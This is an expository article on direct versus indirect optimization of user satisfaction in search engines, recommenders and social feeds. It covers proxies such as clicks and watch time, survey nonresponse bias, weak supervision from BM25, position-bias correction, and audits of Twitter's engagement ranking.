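# Direct and indirect optimization of user satisfaction in interactive systems

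## What it means to optimize user satisfaction directly or indirectly

Direct and indirect optimization are two ways of building a computer system that satisfies the people who use it. In direct optimization, a designer trains the system on users' reports of their satisfaction, such as ratings or survey answers. In indirect optimization, the designer trains it on a related problem, such as predicting which links people will click, and hopes that the solution will also satisfy users. The terms come from research on interactive systems, which people use in repeated turns of request and response. Examples include search engines, voice assistants, chatbots and recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or products to show someone.

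*Optimizing Interactive Systems with Data-Driven Objectives* (Li, Grotov and colleagues, 2018) describes an interaction in which the user acts first, the system replies, and they continue until the user stops, either satisfied or frustrated. Satisfaction here means how good the experience was for that user. This is narrower than welfare, since a person can enjoy an evening of videos and regret it a week later. The system's owner may also want something else, such as advertising revenue. The paper states that a system and its users always share the goal of a good experience, which is better read as a stipulation about what such systems are for than as a finding about the companies that run them.

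### Supervised learning and reinforcement learning

Designers train these systems mostly by two methods. Supervised learning starts from examples with answers attached. Each example pairs an input $x_i$, say a query and a web page, with a label $y_i$, say a grade for how well the page fits the query. A model $f_\theta$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$ produces a guess for each input, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how far the guess lies from the label (the squared difference is a common choice). Training searches for the $\theta$ that makes the average loss small:

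$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

After fitting a model to the labels, the designer builds a search engine by computing the model's prediction for every candidate page and putting the pages with the highest predictions at the top. Grotov's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Web Search Engines with Interactions* (2018), describes rankers that combine hundreds or thousands of features into one such score. The arithmetic does not depend on what the labels mean. If the designer supplies star ratings, clicks or the output of an older program, the system ranks pages by a prediction of that quantity.

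Reinforcement learning needs no table of right answers. An agent observes a situation, called the state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The state then changes and the cycle repeats. The rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state is its policy, and training adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over time:

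$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R_{t+1}\right]$$

$R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, when below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the agent is a video recommender, the state could be what the viewer has watched so far, the action the next video, and the reward any number that the designer computes from the viewer's reaction. The method suits cases where the benefit of a response comes several turns later, as when a chatbot asks a clarifying question now and so avoids three wrong answers later. But *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (Li, Kiseleva et al., 2020) observes that most reinforcement learning methods for interactive systems need either feedback from users or a reward defined beforehand.

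### Where the distinction comes from

In their survey of related work, Li and colleagues write that direct optimization aims to maximize user satisfaction directly, while indirect optimization "solves a related problem while hoping that its solution also maximizes user satisfaction". The extended 2020 paper, by a partly different group, repeats the sentence almost word for word, as does Grotov, who co-wrote the 2018 paper. All three works add that direct optimization can use supervised learning or reinforcement learning, and cite a textbook for this.

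For the distinction itself they cite Dehghani, Zamani and colleagues (2017), *Neural Ranking Models with Weak Supervision*, a paper on search that neither sorts methods into direct and indirect nor discusses user satisfaction. Dehghani and colleagues trained neural networks to rank documents using labels from BM25, an older formula that scores a document by the query words it contains, and then tested the networks against human judgements of relevance. Their work is an example of indirect optimization, but the general statement of the distinction seems to originate in the later work. The closest they come to it is a criticism of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a neural network. Developers usually train embeddings on which words occur near each other, an objective that differs from that of most search tasks. The same kind of mismatch means that indirect optimization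 may not improve user satisfaction, though the criticism itself concerns only the quality of search results.

Li and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can optimize satisfaction directly, but their examples fit this definition only loosely. In one, the reward is the number of satisfied clicks in a search session. In another, on dialogue, the designers wrote rewards for ease of answering, information flow and semantic coherence. None of these rewards is a user's satisfaction, or even a user's statement about it. A designer can choose the learning method and the quantity to maximize independently. For example, a designer can fit a supervised model to survey answers or to clicks, and can reward a reinforcement learner for each thumbs-up or for each minute of viewing.

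Li and colleagues criticize rewards that designers write by hand. They argue that such rewards require expert knowledge, are expensive to maintain, and do not carry over from one task to the next. They also argue that these rewards rarely match what the user experiences, so a system that maximizes one cannot be expected to give the best experience. The 2020 version supports this with an example from dialogue research. BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the overlap between a program's output and a reference text, works badly for chatbots because a remark in a conversation has many good replies, and most of them share few words with the reference. This is a fair example of a mismatch, but neither paper measured how often hand-written objectives mislead in live systems, since both tested their own method only in simulation.

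### Satisfaction, reported satisfaction and the proxy

Li and colleagues define direct optimization, but they also concede in their introduction that "only the user can observe their own experience" and conclude that interactive systems cannot directly optimize their behaviour. Taken literally, then, their definition describes something no system can do. The 2020 version of the paper gives the example of digital assistants, which most people use without leaving a rating. Ratings from every user would help, but the designer would still have only the ratings, not the experiences.

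The contradiction goes away once three quantities have separate names. Let $U$ be satisfaction, how good the experience was for the user. Let $M$ be reported satisfaction, what the user says about the experience in a rating, a survey answer or a thumbs-up. And let $P$ be a proxy, some other quantity that a designer optimizes in place of satisfaction because it is easier to observe, such as clicks or watch time. Write $\pi$ for the system's policy, here in the broad sense of whatever rule turns requests into responses, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the average over users and requests when the system follows that rule. The designer wants the policy that achieves

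$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[U].$$

Nobody can compute this quantity. Direct optimization puts $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[M]$ in its place, and indirect optimization puts $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[P]$.

Both routes therefore use a stand-in for satisfaction, and they differ only in the kind of evidence it gives. $M$ is a user's answer to a question about the experience. If the user understands the question and answers honestly, the answer is evidence about $U$ whatever the system did beforehand. $P$ is some other event, so using it requires an argument that connects it with satisfaction. According to *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), records of behaviour are noisy, because personal preference and the season also affect what people do, and they are often insufficient for measuring intention or satisfaction. Facebook, Google and LinkedIn accordingly run surveys alongside their behavioural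 data. The advantage of behavioural data is quantity, since the logs record every visitor.

Reports go wrong in two ways. People who answer may misstate their experience, out of politeness or because the scale is coarse. And many people do not answer, so the designer never sees the average of $M$ over all users, only the average over those who replied. If $U$ and $M$ are on the same scale, the total error splits into two parts:

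$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid \text{answered}] - \mathbb{E}[U] = \big(\mathbb{E}[M \mid \text{answered}] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{answered}]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{answered}] - \mathbb{E}[U]\big)$$

The first bracket is misreporting by the people who answered, and the second is the difference in satisfaction between them and users as a whole. A constant error would do no harm, because it wouldn't change the ranking of the candidate systems. But if the error is larger for some responses than for others, training can raise the score by favouring responses whose errors overstate satisfaction.

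The second bracket could be large. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* gives an average response rate of 4.4% for mail surveys and 0.75% for online ones. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018), a study of a customer-service chat, indicates the direction the error can take. The researchers trained neural networks on chats that customers had rated, then used them to predict ratings for the larger number of unrated chats. Based on these predictions, customers who gave no rating probably had worse experiences than those who did. This evidence is weaker than a follow-up interview would be because it relies on a model's predictions, but it is consistent with the idea that satisfied customers are more likely to respond.

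### Borderline cases

Some data look like reported satisfaction but are not. For example, search companies pay people to grade how well pages fit a set of queries. These grades belong under $P$ because the raters did not have the need behind the query and are judging the page rather than their own experience. Similarly, a contractor who picks the better of two chatbot answers to a stranger's question supplies a proxy, while a user who presses thumbs-up on the answer to their own question supplies $M$. If the company asks its raters to use the system for an errand of their own and then rate how it went, the result is also $M$, but only for a population of paid raters.

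Grotov says such grades have good repeatability but warns that they are expensive and that a ranker's score on them may not reflect users' satisfaction. When he compared statistical models of clicking, he found that clicks and graded relevance correlate, but that optimizing for each produces different rankings. He takes this as a reason to learn from users' behaviour. The argument is not decisive, because clicks are also flawed. People click on the top result partly because it is at the top, and the comparison does not show which of the two proxies is closer to $U$.

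Return visits are also a proxy for satisfaction. They are one form of engagement, the general term for observed use of a system. Li and colleagues assume in their 2020 paper that users have reason to continue with a system if they are getting some value from it. This is often true, but people also come back out of habit or because the first visit did not settle the matter. Continued use within a single session is even weaker evidence of satisfaction because, as Li and colleagues describe, users leave when they find the answer at once as well as when they give up.

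The proposal by Li and colleagues is the hardest case to classify. They infer the reward that would explain users' logged behaviour (a technique called inverse reinforcement learning), then optimize the system for that reward. They intend the inferred reward as an estimate of $U$ and hypothesize that it comes closer to actual satisfaction than a hand-written objective does. By the definitions above, this is indirect optimization, because no user has reported anything. The argument linking this proxy to satisfaction is more careful than the usual one for clicks, because the designer does not have to decide in advance which behaviour is a good sign. But it assumes that users act, at least approximately, so as to get what they want, and that they want roughly the same things. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a system with many different users can violate the second assumption. The first fails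 when someone keeps scrolling against their own better judgement, and the inferred reward would then count the scrolling as something they wanted.

Optimization is still direct when it uses a model to predict survey answers for people who never saw the survey. The model may take clicks and watch time as inputs, but it estimates $M$, and the designer maximizes that estimate.

### An example with two videos

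Suppose a recommender has to choose between two videos. Video A is a clip that holds back its punchline until the last seconds. Viewers watch it for 60 seconds on average, and it satisfies 40% of them. Video B shows how to fix a dripping tap. Viewers watch it for 35 seconds on average, and it satisfies 70% of them. After either video, the site asks viewers whether they were satisfied. For video A, 4% of satisfied viewers answer, perhaps because they are fans of the performer, compared with 1% of dissatisfied viewers. For video B, 2% of each group answer. Everyone who answers tells the truth. These invented figures work out as follows for 10,000 viewers of each video.

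| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Average watch time ($P$) | 60 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Satisfied viewers ($U$) | 4,000 (40%) | 7,000 (70%) |
| Satisfied viewers who answer | 160 | 140 |
| Dissatisfied viewers who answer | 60 | 60 |
| Reported satisfaction ($M$) | 160 of 220, about 73% | 140 of 200, or 70% |

A designer who optimizes watch time recommends A, which is the wrong choice. A survey, the natural remedy for this familiar failure of indirect optimization, also favors A, by 73% to 70%. So does counting thumbs-ups per view, since A collects 160 and B only 140.

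The survey can pick the wrong video even when everyone answers honestly. Here the first bracket of the error is zero for both videos, so the whole error comes from who answered. This is easiest to see in odds, the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied people. The odds among those who answer equal the true odds multiplied by $k$, the response rate of satisfied viewers divided by that of dissatisfied viewers. A's true odds are 4 to 6 and B's are 7 to 3, which is 3.5 times as high. With $k = 1$ for B, the survey puts A ahead when A's $k$ exceeds 3.5, and here it is 4. If A's $k$ were 3, its reported satisfaction would be 67% and the survey would pick the right video. Unequal response rates also leave the ranking unchanged if $k$ is the same for both videos. With $k = 4$ for B as well, B would report about 90% satisfaction and stay ahead.

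A randomized experiment would give the same wrong result. Assigning viewers to A or B at random would make the two audiences alike, but the people who answer would still not be a random sample of either audience. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) makes the general point that when answering is optional, the version a user receives can affect both how the user feels and whether the user responds. The designer would not notice anything odd in the overall response rates, which are 2.2% for A and 2.0% for B. One correction, used by the recommender in *USM* (2024), is to adjust the first model with a second one that predicts who will submit the survey. But the second model can only use what the system observes, and in this example A's viewers answer because of their satisfaction, which the system can't observe in people who don't answer.

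## Training on borrowed labels, clicks and watch time

The cheapest labels for training a search engine come from an older search engine. BM25, the formula from which Dehghani and colleagues took theirs, needs neither training nor users. It scores a document $d$ for a query $q$ by adding up a contribution from each query word $t$:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{f_{t,d}\,(k_1+1)}{f_{t,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

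Here $f_{t,d}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $\text{idf}(t)$ is large for words that few documents contain, and $|d|/L$ is the document's length divided by the average length. The constant $k_1$ limits how much repetition helps, and $b$ sets the penalty on long documents. The formula matches words rather than meanings, so for the query "car repair", a guide that says "automobile" instead of "car" scores only for "repair".

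### A neural network that learns from BM25

Dehghani and colleagues collected more than six million queries that people had typed into AOL's search engine in the spring of 2006. They used BM25 to score documents for each query in two collections: Robust04, about half a million news articles, and ClueWeb, about 50 million web pages. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each query and trained a neural network on those scores, without any human judgements or clicks. Training on labels from an imperfect automatic source instead of from people is called weak supervision.

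Write $s_{q,d}$ for the score that BM25 gives a document and $S(q,d;\theta)$ for the network's own score. The simplest loss is pointwise. It takes one document at a time and penalizes the squared difference between the two scores:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(S(q_i,d_i;\theta)-s_{q_i,d_i}\big)^2$$

A pairwise loss takes two documents for the same query, $d$ and $d'$, and looks only at their order. For one such pair the hinge loss is

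$$\max\Big\{0,\;\varepsilon-\text{sign}\big(s_{q,d}-s_{q,d'}\big)\big(S(q,d;\theta)-S(q,d';\theta)\big)\Big\}$$

Suppose BM25 gives the two documents scores of 14.2 and 11.0. The squared loss pushes the network's scores towards those two numbers. The hinge loss drops to zero once the network scores $d$ above $d'$ by the margin $\varepsilon$, whatever the two scores are. The third loss tested, cross-entropy, trains the network to predict the probability that $d$ belongs above $d'$. The target for this probability is $s_{q,d}/(s_{q,d}+s_{q,d'})$.

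They measured the results by mean average precision. A query's average precision is calculated by finding, for each relevant document in the ranking, what share of the documents up to and including it are relevant, then averaging those shares. If a query has two relevant documents, at ranks 1 and 4, its average precision is $(1/1+2/4)/2=0.75$. For networks that learned their own word embeddings, the means over all test queries were as follows.

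| Ranker | Robust04 | ClueWeb |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.2503 | 0.1021 |
| Network, squared loss | 0.2423 | 0.1002 |
| Network, hinge loss | 0.2811 | 0.1306 |
| Network, cross-entropy loss | 0.2837 | 0.1387 |

The network trained with cross-entropy loss beat BM25 by over 13% on Robust04 and over 35% on ClueWeb. The network trained with hinge loss beat it by about 12% and 28%.

The network outperformed BM25 even though all its training labels came from BM25. A network that copied BM25's order exactly would perform exactly as well as BM25, so the gain has to come from places where the network departs from its labels, and those changes must improve the ranking more often than not. Dehghani and colleagues credit the objective, the input and the amount of data. A network trained on order doesn't have to reproduce the precise values of BM25's scores, which are imperfect anyway. The table supports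 this explanation, since the network trained to reproduce those values did slightly worse than BM25.

The input mattered at least as much. When the researchers gave the hinge-loss network the same statistics that BM25 uses, such as word counts and document lengths, it overfitted and its score fell to 0.194 on Robust04. Ready-made embeddings from a news corpus also did badly. Embeddings learned during training let the network treat related words as partial matches, which is how the guide to automobile repair could rise in the ranking. Learning them takes a great many examples, and BM25 can easily supply billions. Human labels were too scarce for this. A network trained only on human judgements scored 0.179 on Robust04, well below BM25, while one trained first on BM25 labels and then on human judgements scored 0.291.

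All these figures come from TREC relevance judgements on 250 queries for Robust04 and 200 for ClueWeb. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations in which assessors decide whether a document is relevant to a topic. The study tests the link from BM25 scores to relevance. It did not measure whether searchers were satisfied, so the link from relevance to satisfaction remains an assumption.

BM25 alone is also a fairly weak baseline. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, collected results on Robust04 from 109 papers and found no upward trend between 2005 and 2018. Their baseline combined BM25 with RM3, a technique that adds words from the top-ranked documents to the query and searches again. It scored between 0.299 and 0.303, higher than the best weakly supervised network. The comparison is rough because they tuned their baseline on judged queries, while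 Dehghani and colleagues trained without any. They also do not discuss that network. Still, the scores suggest that a well-tuned classical method could have achieved much of the gain on news articles.

### Later work on weak supervision

Other researchers confirmed that a model can outperform the method that labelled its training data, though it often remained well behind models trained on human labels. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Passage Ranking with Weak Supervision*, trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on BM25 labels. On WikipassageQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, it put a relevant passage first for 52% of questions, against 49% for BM25. Training on a majority vote among four automatic labellers raised this to 56%, and training on human labels raised it to 70%. The source of the labels also matters. MacAvaney, Hui and Yates (2017), in *An Approach for Weakly-Supervised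 Deep Information Retrieval*, used *New York Times* headlines as queries and their articles as the relevant documents. One network learned more from the headlines than from 19,000 human judgements, while others did worse. Some headlines make poor queries, such as "When Bird Flies In", the headline of a story about the basketball player Larry Bird.

A network trained on borrowed labels can also relabel the data for the next network. In *Generalized Weak Supervision for Neural Information Retrieval*, Lien, Zamani and Croft (2023) repeated this process. On WikipassageQA, BM25 scored 0.54 on nDCG@10, a measure of the quality of the top ten results. BERT scored 0.63 after one round of weak supervision and 0.77 with the best version of the repeated process.

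Large language models have since taken over part of the labelling, but the goal in the following studies is still relevance. *Augmented Relevance Datasets with Fine-Tuned Small LLMs* (2025) reports that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters produce relevance labels close to human ones, and that training on the extra labels improves rankers. In *Beyond Contrastive Learning* (2025), a ranker trained only on synthetic data scored 52.6 on a standard test, compared with 41.7 for BM25 and 57.7 for the same base model trained on real labelled passages. *Aligning Web Query Generation with Ranking Objectives via Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that machine-written queries vary in quality and still lag behind human data.

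### Clicks and the order of results

Clicks, unlike raters' grades, come from the person doing the search. They can also be collected where grades cannot. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, point out that it is hardly possible to use outside judges for searches of someone's private files.

The trouble is that people can click only on results they have looked at, and they look mostly at the top of the page. Joachims and colleagues model this position bias with a number $p_r$, the probability that a user examines the result at rank $r$. In the simplest version, users click on a result exactly when they examine it and find it relevant:

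$$\Pr(\text{click on } d \text{ at rank } r)=p_r\cdot\text{rel}(d),\qquad \text{rel}(d)\in\{0,1\}$$

A learner that reads each click as a vote for relevance will therefore tend to reproduce whatever order the old system used.

The remedy is to weight each click by $1/p_r$, a technique known as inverse propensity scoring. To evaluate a new ranking on $n$ logged searches, the learner computes

$$\hat{R}(\text{new})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{d\text{ clicked in search }i}\frac{\text{rank}_{\text{new}}(d)}{p_{r_i(d)}}$$

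where $r_i(d)$ is the rank at which the user originally saw the document. Training makes this quantity small, which means moving clicked documents up. If only one user in ten looks at rank 10, a click there counts ten times as much as a click at a rank that everyone examines. A relevant document at rank 10 gets a tenth of the clicks it would have received in full view, each with ten times the weight, and on average the two effects cancel. The estimate is then correct even though the log is skewed, provided every $p_r$ is above zero.

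The values of $p_r$ come from a small experiment. For a fraction of searches, the engine swaps the top result with the one at rank $j$. Only a document's place changes, so the ratio of its click rates at ranks $j$ and $1$ estimates $p_j/p_1$. Ratios are enough because multiplying every $p_r$ by the same constant would not change which ranking comes out best. Swapping makes some users' results worse, but far less than showing everyone a random order would. The rest of the training data can come from ordinary logs.

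Joachims and colleagues first tested the method on clicks simulated from a Yahoo collection with human relevance grades. They set $p_r=1/r$ and made about a third of the clicks land on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted learner approached the performance of one trained on the complete human grades. The unweighted learner hardly improved, and giving it five times as many clicks had no effect, because its error came from bias rather than a shortage of data. When clicks were scarce, the unweighted learner did better, because a few heavily weighted clicks make the weighted estimate erratic. Capping the largest weights reduces this problem but introduces some bias.

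They then ran the method on a working search engine for scientific articles, using 21 days of logs with about 7,200 clicks. It significantly outperformed the engine's hand-tuned ranker in an interleaving test, which mixes the results of two rankers into one list and counts which ranker's results get more clicks. Because clicks were used both to train the method and to evaluate it, the experiment leaves open whether the engine's users were more satisfied.

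The weighting corrects for position and for nothing else. Let $c(d)$ be the probability that a user who examines $d$ clicks on it, for whatever reason. The weights cancel $p_r$, so the expected value of the objective for a given search is

$$\sum_{d}\text{rank}_{\text{new}}(d)\cdot c(d)$$

and the order that makes this sum smallest puts the documents with the highest $c(d)$ first. Joachims and colleagues prove that accidental clicks do no lasting harm if $c(d)$ takes one value for all relevant documents and a lower value for all irrelevant ones. But a misleading title breaks this assumption. If 70% of the people who see such a title click on it, and 50% click on a plainly titled page that would help them, the learner puts the misleading page first, and more data will only make it surer of the mistake. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) describes a click in this setting as a user revealing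 that a document is relevant. On the open web, where publishers write their titles in order to attract clicks, this is too generous.

For reasons like this, some search companies prefer to supplement clicks. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) describes a deployed system and argues against training rankers on activity logs alone. The system produces relevance labels by combining rules from subject experts with outside sources of knowledge.

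### Satisfied searchers who do not click

A misleading title can attract clicks from users who are then dissatisfied. Users can also be satisfied without clicking, for example when they search for tomorrow's weather and read the forecast on the results page. Li, Huffman and Tokuda named this "good abandonment" in 2009, and their examination of abandoned queries suggested that it was more common on phones than on computers. Since then, search engines have put many more answers on the results page.

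In a click log, good abandonment looks the same as giving up. If a designer trains the engine to maximize the share of searches that end in a click, each question it answers on the results page lowers its score, and showing only a link to the forecast can raise it. Weighting clicks by position does not help, because the sum above includes only clicked documents. A search without a click adds nothing to it, whether the searcher left happy or annoyed. A designer can look for other traces, such as how long the answer stayed on the screen or whether the same person soon typed a similar query. These are better clues than the missing click, but they are also proxies.

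Counting queries instead of clicks leads to a different mistake. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi et al., 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug showed some users very poor results. Those users made over 10% more queries each and brought in over 30% more revenue each than users who saw the normal engine. The company wanted to increase both measures, so a team that judged the experiment by them would have released the bug to everyone. Queries rose because people who couldn't find what they needed searched again, and revenue rose because the advertisements looked better next to bad results and drew more clicks.

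Kohavi and colleagues explain the error by splitting the number of queries into factors:

$$\text{queries}=\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\text{users}$$

The total number of queries a search engine receives is the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session, where a session is a stretch of searching that ends after half an hour without activity. A controlled experiment fixes the number of users by design, so only the two ratios can change. When the engine gets better, queries per session should fall because people find things quickly, and sessions per user should rise because people who like the engine come back with their next question. A rise in total queries can therefore mean that the engine got better or that it got worse.

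Suppose a hypothetical average user makes 2 queries in each of 10 sessions a month, or 20 in all. After a bug like this one, the same user might make 2.3 queries in each of 9.6 sessions, or about 22. Total queries rise by a tenth even though the user comes back less often. The problem would have been visible in sessions per user, the metric that Kohavi and colleagues recommend as the main goal for a search engine. It would also have been visible in queries per session, provided the rise was read as a bad sign. But queries per session is unsafe as a target on its own, because an engine can also lower it by making people give up after one try.

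Sessions per user, like any count of return visits, reflects habit as well as satisfaction. It also responds slowly. Kohavi and colleagues found that running an experiment longer does little to narrow the uncertainty in this metric, so a team may need a very large number of users to detect a modest change. Teams are tempted to use queries and revenue instead, partly because those metrics move within days.

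### From clicks to watch time

In its early years YouTube recommended videos that people were likely to click on, which rewarded uploaders for exaggerated titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it began to favour watch time, the number of minutes people spend on a video. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, recalled in a 2021 article, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, that views immediately fell by 20% and that the company accepted the loss because it expected viewers to get more value.

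Covington, Adams and Sargin, three Google engineers, published the method behind the newer ranking in 2016 in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. The training data are impressions, which are occasions when the site displayed a video's thumbnail to someone. The model is a form of logistic regression, which normally predicts the odds of a click, meaning the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions without one. The engineers gave each impression without a click a weight of 1 and each click a weight equal to the time $T_i$ that the person then spent watching. With $N$ impressions and $k$ clicks, the odds that the model learns become

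$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}T_i}{N-k}=\frac{\bar{T}}{1-k/N}\approx\bar{T}$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the average watch time per impression, counting zero for people who did not click. The approximation is good when few impressions lead to a click. A standard click model thus turns into a model of expected watch time with almost no change to the software.

Suppose two videos each get 1,000 impressions. One has a sensational thumbnail and draws 50 clicks, but viewers leave after 20 seconds on average. The other draws 20 clicks, and viewers stay for three minutes on average. The sensational video ranks first by clicks but second by weighted odds, which are $1{,}000/950\approx1.1$ for it and $3{,}600/980\approx3.7$ for the other video.

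Watch time is an improvement over clicks, because a person who leaves after 20 seconds has given some evidence of disappointment. But it also depends on things that have little to do with satisfaction, such as the length of the video. A viewer who gives up halfway through a 20-minute video adds more watch time than one who is delighted by a four-minute video. Watch time also doesn't capture the benefit of saving people time, as with the short repair video in the earlier example. Goodrow acknowledges that minutes differ in value and describes how YouTube added viewer surveys to its ranking, which is a move towards direct optimization.

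In 2016, Covington, Adams and Sargin mentioned thumbs-ups and surveys, but explained that they trained on viewing behaviour because there is far more of it, enough to recommend obscure videos that hardly anyone has rated. Dehghani and colleagues used BM25 for a similar reason. In both cases accurate labels were too scarce to train the model, so the designers used plentiful labels that were somewhat wrong.

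### Engagement ranking and the Twitter audit

Social media feeds combine many such signals. For each post that a user might see, the ranking model predicts the probability of several kinds of engagement, and the feed then sorts posts by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,x)=\sum_{k}w_k\,\hat{p}_k(u,x)$$

Here $\hat{p}_k(u,x)$ is the probability, predicted by machine learning, that user $u$ will respond to post $x$ with engagement of type $k$, such as a like, a repost or a reply. The company chooses the weights $w_k$, which determine how much a reply counts relative to a like. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) used ten types of engagement, one of which was staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

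Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether this ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online platform for paid tasks. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person. The researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed at the same moment. Participants then rated all the tweets in shuffled order, without knowing which list each came from. The questions covered the author's emotions, the participant's own emotions, politics where it applied, and whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

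The chronological list is a useful comparison because it reflects whom users chose to follow. If an angry tweet appears in both lists, the user may simply follow angry people. The audit also required participants to answer about every tweet, so its results, unlike those of ordinary satisfaction surveys, don't depend on which tweets moved people to respond. The question about wanting similar tweets asks about future content rather than the experience just past, so it doesn't quite measure satisfaction, but it comes much closer than a click does.

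The algorithm's picks expressed more anger than the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after seeing them. They also felt angrier and, by a smaller amount, happier. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry. They reasoned that a platform that tests its rankings for user retention would settle on one that puts people in a good mood.

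The audit's closest measure of satisfaction is which tweets people wanted to see. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the chronological list for political tweets, by 0.18. Twitter's own randomized experiments had shown that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the site. Engagement therefore had some value as a proxy in this case, but the small average improvement came with a clear loss on political tweets, the kind of content that provokes the strongest reactions. Both differences are small and come from one fortnight on one platform. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally.

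A newer audit of the same platform may explain the loss. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users in the autumn of 2024. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values users professed. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Among these posts, the ones the algorithm favoured tended to conflict with users' values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

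Epstein and colleagues suspect that when users reply to a post to object to it, the algorithm shows them more posts like it. People's likes and reposts matched their stated values, but their replies matched them much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Users often reply to object, and in the code that Twitter released in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence on individual behaviour is thin (961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people), and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. If they are right, part of the problem is the choice of weights, which a company could correct without giving up engagement data.

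Milli and colleagues looked at a more thorough change, ranking by the survey answers themselves. For each participant, they scored the roughly 20 tweets from both lists, giving a tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. They then kept the ten tweets with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. The tweets in the resulting timeline expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in the algorithm's timeline.

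Splitting the political tweets by side reveals the drawback. The timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because attacks on the reader's own side had gone, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Participants' feelings about the two political camps did not differ significantly from those after the algorithm's picks. The ranking succeeded if the goal was to give individual users what they said they wanted, since they had asked for agreeable politics. The objection concerns its effect on public debate.

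When two tweets had the same survey score, the researchers tried putting the less hostile one first instead of choosing at random. This sharply reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The tie-breaking rule had a lot of influence because ties are common with only three possible scores and about 20 tweets.

The researchers assembled both timelines from tweets that participants had already rated, and nobody used either one. Twitter's engagement ranking had selected about half of those tweets. A platform could choose from far more posts, including civil posts from the other side, which were rare in the sample. It would also have to predict users' ratings, since users cannot rate every post before the system decides whether to show it.

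## When solving the related problem also serves the user

Plentiful but somewhat inaccurate labels improved the results in some of these cases and worsened them in others. The effect depends largely on what the designer replaced. Keeping the right label and changing only the loss function carries a small risk, which a theorem quantifies. Replacing the label, or the outcome behind it, requires assumptions that are harder to check. A replacement that works well at first can also stop working when the system optimizes it hard.

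### A different loss on the same label

Suppose a model predicts whether users were satisfied, and its training labels are correct: $y=+1$ for a satisfied user and $y=-1$ for a dissatisfied one. The model computes a score $f(x)$ and predicts satisfaction when the score is positive. The designer wants few wrong predictions, but the error rate is hard to minimize directly because a small change to the model usually leaves every prediction unchanged, so the error rate doesn't show which way to adjust the model. Designers therefore replace the error rate with a surrogate loss, a function that is easier to minimize. Two common choices are the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-yf(x))$, and the squared loss, $(1-yf(x))^2$.

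Write $R(f)$ for the model's error rate and $R^*$ for the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve. $R_\phi(f)$ and $R_\phi^*$ are the corresponding averages for the surrogate loss $\phi$. Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe proved in 2006 that

$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big)\;\le\;R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*$$

where the function $\psi$ depends on the loss. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey that Bartlett co-wrote, gives $\psi(\theta)=|\theta|$ for the hinge loss, $\theta^2$ for the squared loss and $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ for the exponential loss $e^{-yf(x)}$. Solving for $\theta$ shows how much extra error each loss allows.

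| Excess surrogate loss | Hinge | Squared | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

A model whose hinge loss is within 0.04 of the minimum makes at most 4 more mistakes per 100 users than the best possible rule. With the squared loss, a model equally close to the minimum can make up to 20 more.

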